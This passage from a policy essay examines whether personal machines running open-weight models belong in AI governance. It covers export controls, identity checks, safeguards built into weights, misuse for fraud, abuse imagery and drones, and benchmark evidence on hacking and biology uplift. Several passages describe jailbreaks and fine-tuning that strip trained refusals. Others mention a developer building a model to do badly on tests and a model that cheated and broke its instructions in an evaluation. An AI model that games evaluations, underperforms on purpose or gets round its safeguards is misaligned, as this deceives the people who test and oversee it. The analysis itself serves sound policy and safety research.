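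The last control is to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It announced the shutdown the same day.

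The letter didn't give details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. The shutdown didn't last, since Hugging Face's staff tried Fable, among other models, the following month.

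If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter to the developer of an open-weight model, the developer could have closed its hosted service and deleted the model from its website. But anyone who had already downloaded it could have kept using it, and the developer would not have known who or where most of these users were. Being unable to stop them would be a serious weakness if the model were dangerous, but it would have protected users if the government had made a mistake, as Anthropic believes it did in June.

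| Control | Who operates it | What happens with local inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer, through training | Survive until a user alters the weights, though jailbreaks can get past them |
| Input and output filters | Provider | Fail, unless the user installs some |
| Account bans | Provider | Fail |
| Identity checks | Provider, sometimes with a payment company | Fail |
| Usage logs | Provider | Fail, apart from records on the user's own machine |
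| Incident reporting | Developer or provider | Survives only for incidents that somebody else notices |
| Later patches | Developer or provider | Fail for anyone who keeps the old copy |
| Withdrawal of the model | Provider, sometimes on a government's order | Fails for every existing copy |

### Identity checks on rented chips

A person who rents a chip to run an open-weight model still has an account with a cloud company, so a know-your-customer rule could restore the identity check. The United States has considered several such rules since 2024, but none would give the government any information about a computer that its user owns and operates locally.

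*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2024) proposed that American cloud companies collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The companies would have to verify the identity of only their foreign customers, and tell the Commerce Department when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

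The proposal applies to hardware that a customer reaches through a third party, so it doesn't cover privately owned machines. The training reports would also not cover most people who rent a chip to run a finished model, since they aren't training anything. Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would work at all, because malicious users know how to avoid them.

The consultation closed in April 2024, but the rule still isn't final. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the training reports were originally based. The identity checks are based on an older order,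 from January 2021.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote use of American chips as well as their export. It had not become law by mid-November. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

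The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as use of an item by a foreign person, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. This leaves out anyone using a computer in the same room. Read literally, the definition might include a foreign student who connects to a gaming computer at home from a university library, but only if the Commerce Secretary decided that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

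BIS went ahead without the bill and released an interim rule on foreign data centers on 16 November 2026. The rule was to take effect on publication, scheduled for three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers will need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data center checks its customers.

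Twelve million points equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 1,800 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards. A person who rents one chip to run a downloaded model is nowhere near the limit. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported the bill apparently because it thought it needed new authority. (The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its exception for low processing performance.)

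### Protections inside the weights

A downloaded model runs without the provider's servers, so any protection that comes with it has to be in the weights. Trained refusals are in the weights but are easy to remove, probably because the model still has the knowledge needed to answer. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from learning that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used an automatic filter to remove documents related to biological threats from a training set, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models did, but performed as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models were substantially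 resistant, lasting more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections added after the main training.

That attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The gaming card assumed earlier could do this in about a day and a half, if memory were not a problem. So computing power would not stop a determined attacker from going further than the researchers did. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text might be harder, especially for someone who doesn't know the subject.

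O'Brien and colleagues also found a more basic limit to filtering. A filtered model can still use dangerous information when somebody puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a user who lacks the right documents much more than one who has them on the same laptop.

OpenAI used this kind of filtering for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that it might make models "naive", so that they fail to detect malicious use. He also doubted that leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved. His first objection matters most for a hosted model or one that still has its refusals. Once a user has removed the refusals, a model will help even if it can detect malicious use, so losing that ability matters less.

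The method probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out a narrow body of specialist text without making a chatbot noticeably worse at ordinary work. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, and a coding model without that skill would be a poor product.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's protections hard to remove, without changing the training data. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned the model during training as an attacker would, measured how far its protections weakened, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. They reported that the protections withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

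Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then re-examined this and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to how they fine-tuned the models broke protections that had looked durable in the original tests. A developer can only train against the attacks it thinks of, while attackers with their own copy can keep trying new ones indefinitely without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

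Developers also have to apply both approaches before they publish a model. A developer that adopts them today can make its next model harder to misuse, but the copies of Llama 3.3 that people have already downloaded will not change.

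## Fraud, sexual imagery, persuasion and drones

People already use small AI models to defraud and harass others, and armies seem to be putting such models in weapons. This casts doubt on the third premise, that the models consumer hardware can run add no serious risk, even without considering cyberattacks or biological weapons. But these harms are a reason to include personal machines in AI governance only if running models locally adds much to them and no other kind of law handles them better.

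### Four campaigns on old chips

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to measure how much computing such crimes need. Puri studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which fit on one gaming graphics card when quantized to 4 bits.

Puri first collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on the model hub Hugging Face, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The data seem to end in spring 2025, when the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% was a middling score. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

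Puri then estimated the computing that four kinds of campaign would need, and used real cases to set their scale.

| Campaign | Real case | What the simulated models produce |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Phishing | Theft of over $46 million from the company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
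| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude pictures of real people | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate a relative | Each spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |

To find the cost of each item, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The speed that an attacker's hardware has to sustain is then:

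*required speed* = *number of items* × *operations per item* ÷ *length of the campaign*

Puri calculated the memory traffic in the same way. Nobody knows how long the posts would be or which model the attacker would choose, so Puri repeated the calculation many times with random values from a plausible range. Puri also raised the upper estimates tenfold, to allow for extra steps such as researching the victims.

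Ten V100s would exceed even these raised estimates for every campaign, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. Together they read memory about as fast as five RTX 5090 gaming cards. If the estimates were not raised tenfold, a single V100 would apparently be enough.

The disinformation campaign can run on modest hardware because it requires little text. At the top of Puri's range, it consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. An RTX 5090 can generate at most 112 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, it could write the whole campaign in about 25 hours, while the real accounts posted for two weeks.

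### Whether the campaigns would work

Puri admits nobody has fully proven that models of this size can carry out the campaigns successfully. The simulation measures only the cost of producing the material. The phishing estimate, for instance, assumes that the attacker already controls email accounts inside the company, which may be the hardest part of the crime. The disinformation campaign would need thousands of accounts that the social network doesn't close.

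Other studies that Puri cites suggest that small models are good enough for short pieces of content. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human control group, and did about as well as many larger models. In two other studies, people recognised fake pictures and voices from lightweight models only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The evidence on phishing is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model, and Puri relies on a ranking of users' preferences to show that small open models have since overtaken it.

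The phishing and disinformation cases also happened before modern chatbots existed, although a local model would make such crimes cheaper to commit.

A hosted provider might not refuse to help, either. Puri points out that the script for a phone scam can sound much like ordinary telemarketing, so a filter may not tell them apart. A provider could still notice an account that writes thousands of urgent payment requests, and Puri thinks account closures make offline models more attractive to criminals. A local model therefore probably helps with fraud and persuasion mainly by protecting the user from discovery.

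The harm this has done is hard to measure. The FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, but Puri writes that reports of such attacks rarely identify the model the criminals used.

### Why a lower threshold would not help

Puri compared these campaigns with five ordinary workloads and concluded that every workload needs more computing than any campaign. If so, a government that lowered its hardware thresholds far enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate research and business.

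The table gives Puri's estimates for the workloads, except in the disinformation row. That row is calculated from Puri's ranges for the number of posts, post length and model size, assuming two operations per weight for each token.

| Task | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One day of transcription for a call center with 20 staff | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| One day of phishing detection for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
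| The whole disinformation campaign | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

Puri's conclusion is too strong for these figures. The two lightest workloads need far less computing than the disinformation campaign, and only the advertising system clearly needs more. Puri also miscalculates the phishing workload, counting 1,000 employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, as 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Correcting this would raise the workload to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the bottom of the disinformation campaign's range.

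Even so, a disinformation campaign uses about as much computing as a few hours of driving or a modest biology project, so no threshold could block the campaign without also blocking the others. All these totals are also far below the thresholds in force. The largest total is a millionth of the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, although that threshold counts only training.

### Abusive imagery made on personal machines

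The evidence that local models add risk is much stronger for child sexual abuse imagery, because offenders choose them over cloud services. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation with legal permission to view and assess such material. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' tool of choice. IWF analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban users who try to make the material with such services. The offenders worry that companies will keep their data and that police will trace them.

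So the logs and accounts that local inference avoids seem to deter these people. But the finding applies to communities that value anonymity. People who use a website to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may be less careful.

Offenders also adapt image models with small add-on files, which they can make on an ordinary laptop, use offline and share privately. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum. Some reproduce the likeness of identified abuse victims, so new images can depict survivors whose abuse ended years ago.

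The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that part of that increase may reflect where analysts searched and what the public reported. However, open video models also became much more widely available in 2025. In the first half of 2026, analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

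These counts don't show how many of the images came from local models. They also miss images that stay on private devices or pass through encrypted networks, which the IWF thinks are a substantial share. AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

Children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. A British service that helps them remove sexual images from the internet received 420 reports of fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

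Taking a tool offline often comes too late to stop it from spreading. Puri reports that people downloaded DeepNude over 95,000 times in its first week, and that copies appeared on other sites after the original page closed. DeepNude was a lightweight program from 2019, and its hardware needs were far below any threshold that governments have since considered.

### Laws on tools and images

Legislators have mostly responded by punishing what people make, keep or share. In Britain it was already illegal to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, whether or not AI produced them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, so the definition covers a small add-on file on an offline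 laptop.

The offence doesn't apply to the laptop itself or to an ordinary image model that nobody has adapted. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery and will not criminalise AI developers. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they had no reason to suspect what the file was. A website that unknowingly stores such a file for a user isn't liable if it removes the file promptly after learning what it is.

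The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. In August, the official online text still marked the offence covering abuse-image tools as not in force.

British law treats fake intimate pictures of adults similarly. Creating one, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). A further provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for producing such pictures.

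The law differs in other countries. The IWF reports that South Korea punishes people for possessing or even viewing sexually explicit deepfakes. In the United States, as of March 2026, no federal law specifically banned tools for making child abuse images, and one district court had found that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated ones, but not their production. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would ban creating, possessing or sharing AI models for making these images. The directive could cover people who make the images at home for private reasons, whom the EU's new ban on AI systems does not seem to cover.

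Police can enforce these laws without watching everyone's computer, by infiltrating forums, following payments or searching a suspect's devices. With these methods, police will miss careful offenders who work alone.

The British Act does allow one kind of device inspection. Border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying abuse imagery can make them unlock a phone or laptop for a scan, which takes about 15 seconds. The software looks only for images already in a police database. This protects the traveller's other files, but the scan would miss newly generated images. A scan that could recognise new images would have to examine the content of every picture on the device, which would be more intrusive and produce more false alarms.

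### Commercial AI modules in weapons

The user of edge hardware may be an army. Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers that run AI inside robots, cameras and other machines. Ukraine's military intelligence service says it has found them in several Russian weapons, and it lists the foreign parts it identifies on the War and Sanctions website.

One of these weapons is the V2U attack drone, which carries a Jetson Orin inside a Chinese minicomputer. C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components* cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying the drone can select its own targets in flight. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that it probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation less reliable.

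Litnarovych reports in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* that Russia has also fielded an upgraded Geran-2 with AI features, a drone based on an Iranian design. Analysts quoted in UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* say the Jetson Orin module guides the drone on its final approach, even without GPS. This requires local inference, because a drone can't rely on a distant data center when the enemy is jamming its radio link.

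In August 2026 the Ukrainians reported finding an Nvidia Jetson microcomputer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monokhrom. They said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

Ukraine classifies the V2U as an AI weapon, but it is a party to the war, and TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the classification. The evidence about the parts is stronger than the evidence about autonomy, since a module in the wreckage doesn't show how well its software worked.

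American limits on AI chips do not cover Nvidia's Jetson Orin and Thor modules. Based on Nvidia's specifications, the fastest Orin would score about 1,100 on the US Commerce Department's performance scale and the newer Thor about 4,100, both below the limit of 4,800 for chips not meant for data centers. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Nvidia described the Orin modules as "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and startups. It said they are not available in Russia and that it would cut off any distributor that broke American export controls.

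Sanctions can cover such parts because they depend on the destination and the buyer, not on how fast the parts are. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan share a list of goods that Russia's weapons makers especially need, which includes ordinary processors and memory chips. Sanctions can therefore apply even to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia's Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Geran drone.

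As that discovery shows, sanctions have not kept the parts out of Russia. In the past, export control and sanctions officials rarely gave such parts attention, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. Small modules are also easy to resell, and a weapons factory needs only one for each drone. Lowering the AI-chip limit to cover the Jetson would not solve this, because smugglers would keep using resellers. It would also add licence requirements for robot makers in other countries.

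Sanctions restrict some sales of edge hardware, but they target particular buyers and destinations. A student in most other countries can still buy a Jetson and use it unobserved.

### Serious but limited harms

Someone who favours exclusion can accept all this evidence and reply that governments designed compute governance for catastrophes, whereas these harms are serious but limited. A fraud campaign can ruin its victims, but the police can investigate it afterwards, banks can block the next one, and legislators can correct a weak law. Such responses would come too late for a catastrophe that kills millions of people, which helps justify controlling hardware before anyone has done harm. Heim and colleagues set a similar limit on their plan for cloud companies.

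This is a reasonable account of what hardware rules are for, but "limited" describes the harm from a single campaign better than the total harm. Thousands of small frauds can add up to billions of dollars a year. The harm to a person whose abuse images keep circulating may never end, whatever happens to the offender. Puri also argues that a small campaign can matter, because some researchers think the Brexit accounts influenced a major political event. That example is weak because Puri gives no measurement of how many votes the posts changed.

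Accepting this reply also means accepting that the third premise is false as stated, because limited harms can still be serious. The case for exclusion then depends on the fourth premise, that other measures handle the remaining risk better. That seems right for the harms above. Laws against fraud, abusive images and the tools for making such images apply to the people responsible, and sanctions apply to the armies that buy the modules, though enforcement is patchy in every case.

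Puri does not propose controlling personal machines either. Puri discusses testing models for dangerous abilities, using AI to detect scams and cloned voices, adding filters and watermarks, and teaching the public to recognise deception, but sees problems with all of these. For example, a dishonest developer could build a model to do badly on the tests, and many organisations lack the money or staff to run better defences.

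Puri also disputes the claim that small-scale computing does only limited harm, arguing that someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computing to cause a catastrophe. If a model on a personal machine could give that kind of help, punishing the user afterwards would not be enough.

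## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The strongest reason to include personal machines in AI governance would be that they can run models that make a catastrophe possible, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country or an epidemic that somebody starts on purpose. People who discuss this danger often run together three claims:

- Some open-weight model has the necessary capability.
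- A model that fits on a machine at home has it.
- A person at home could use such a model to cause the harm.

A model that needs a rack of data-center chips is evidence only for the claim about open weights. Even if a model runs at home and does well on a test, it may be of little use to someone who has no access to the target's network or has never worked in a laboratory.

### Open-weight models on hacking tests

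The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. Its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, appeared in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding software flaws or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest 8 usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

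GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

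The security research firm Lyptus Research got a similar figure by a different method, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long.

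AISI did not say what hardware it used. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model ran on rented data-center chips (Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300) with its weights stored at 8 bits. The model has 753 billion parameters, so it needs about 753 GB at 8 bits, or about 377 GB at 4 bits.

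At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would need twelve RTX 5090 gaming cards just to hold its weights, but it would fit on a single Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. If it uses about 5% of its weights for each token, the Mac could generate at most 43 tokens per second. So an expensive desktop can probably run a model with hacking skills that only the best hosted models had in February 2026. This is uncertain because CAISI's scores come from the 8-bit version, and the 4-bit version may be less capable.

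By July, though, the best hosted models had moved well ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI warned that its lag figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

CAISI's results on a test called ExploitBench show the size of that jump. A model is given an old version of the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and the fix for one of its flaws, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 such flaws and awards points for each stage of an attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

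Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% in a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). It never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the test's 41 flaws.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete, working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. But they also cite CAISI, which has no such interest and rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking.

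Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security repairs to the Firefox browser into attacks. Firefox's makers publish the code of a repair before the update reaches users, so anyone can study it in the meantime to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this and build an attack that read files and stole passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page. It compromised six recent releases of Firefox, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

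Test scores for GLM-5.3 need careful interpretation. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models, saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks but break its instructions in a separate evaluation. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives it a score on Epoch AI's hacking index that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from its August release, was before Mythos Preview came out. GLM-5.3 may therefore be able to do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well.

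So the claim about open weights is well supported for hacking. But these are all very large models, and the results don't show that a model running on a gaming card could do the same.

### The dispute over small models

Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people were arguing about whether much smaller models could find the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* claimed they could. Fort, who wrote it, works at AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing software flaws.

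Fort tested other models on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take over a machine through the network. Fort extracted the function (a named block of code) that contained the flaw, added some explanation of what it does and where its data come from, and asked eight models to assess its security. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, needs about 10 GB of memory when each weight is stored in 4 bits.

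The models' results differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a 128 GB desktop, worked out the whole problem and suggested the right fix. Qwen3 32B, which fits on a gaming card and had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as safe.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by narrowing the search. Mythos Preview had to find the flawed code among the hundreds of thousands of files in a large operating system. A commenter on the discussion page *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to finding a needle next to a single straw instead of in a haystack.

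Another critic, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six of its runs.

This considerably weakens the original result, because a model that calls most code vulnerable will be right whenever the code is vulnerable. At that rate, a program with 10,000 sound functions would produce about 6,700 false alarms for the user to check. The real rate would probably be lower, because the repaired function looks so much like the flawed one, but even 5% would mean 500.

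Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models with less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave three leading hosted models and two that it classed as open-source the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each of the two flaws. A model named the right function as its main finding in only 3 of the 80 attempts, and no model gave a complete explanation. When Semgrep supplied just the function, as Fort had, the models did much better. Qwen 3.6-plus explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw works in six of eight attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight.

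Semgrep's test is sometimes taken as proof that small models can't do what large ones can. It doesn't show that, because the leading hosted models also failed on whole files, and Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview. What it does show is that choosing where to look matters a great deal. (*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which also gives models the right file, describes its own set-up as a diagnostic and not a realistic search for bugs.)

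Fort had written that the experiments did not demonstrate discovery from start to finish, but the post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* criticizes people for citing them as if they did. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, called the smaller model "just as good" but noted that it needs more scaffolding, the surrounding software that selects code, sends it to the model and checks the answers.

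Scaffolding probably determines how much a small model can do. AISLE says its system, which has used various models, has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed. Some of those models were hosted, so this isn't direct evidence about local ones. But a security expert could build similar software around a local model, use it to rank thousands of functions, and run a program to check each suspected flaw. A novice who only asked the model to find a flaw would mostly get false alarms.

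### Hacking with one graphics card

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, a Spanish team has since tested small models on a harder task, using hardware an individual can own. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on one 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 workstation card.

Each model received the source code of a real program and a written description of a known flaw in it. It then had to make a file that crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. The team tested twelve combinations of model and weight format on ten such tasks, with three runs per task and a two-hour limit per run.

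The models succeeded in 85% of runs on the six easier tasks and 19% on the four harder ones, though almost any file would pass two of the easier tasks. The table shows how the 27-billion-parameter model improved from one generation to the next. Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, and people were running Qwen3.8 by August.

| Model, 27 billion parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Harder runs solved, of 12 |
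|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 16 | 54 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 16 | 54 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 8 | 27 GB | 8 |

The 8-bit version of Qwen3.8 did better partly because it ran faster. The 16-bit version reached the two-hour limit in seven of the twelve runs. Using fewer bits also did little harm to the older Qwen3.5. At 4 bits, its weights take up only 14 GB, and it succeeded in 19 of 30 runs across all ten tasks, compared with 18 at 16 bits.

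In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model identified the right function and correctly explained the flaw. When a model failed, it was usually because it couldn't turn the explanation into a working file. In one run, Qwen3.5 submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte, so the program rejected them before reaching the flawed code.

This is the best evidence so far that a model at home has some serious hacking ability, but it is fairly modest. Somebody had already found and described the flaws, and crashing a program is a much earlier stage of an attack than taking control of it. But attackers often start from a published flaw, as in the Firefox experiment, and in only about half a year the models went from 1 success in 12 to 8.

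To cause a catastrophe, an attacker also has to get into a particular network, avoid detection, and damage something that people can't quickly replace. AISI's simulated networks have mostly lacked defenders who respond to an intruder, and AISI has not measured how much the models it tested would help a human attacker.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Making a biological weapon, unlike carrying out a cyberattack, is partly manual work. A model can write instructions, but somebody has to follow them with living cells and laboratory equipment, and much of the skill comes from practice.

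Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with that part. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and later GPT-5, with the companies' safety filters off.

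Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use as a harmless carrier of genes. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much.

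Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them, though some benefit is more likely than none. The group with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, but even this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

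Participants' accounts suggest why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold and move things. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, which novices could not easily spot. Participants who used the models more did not do better.

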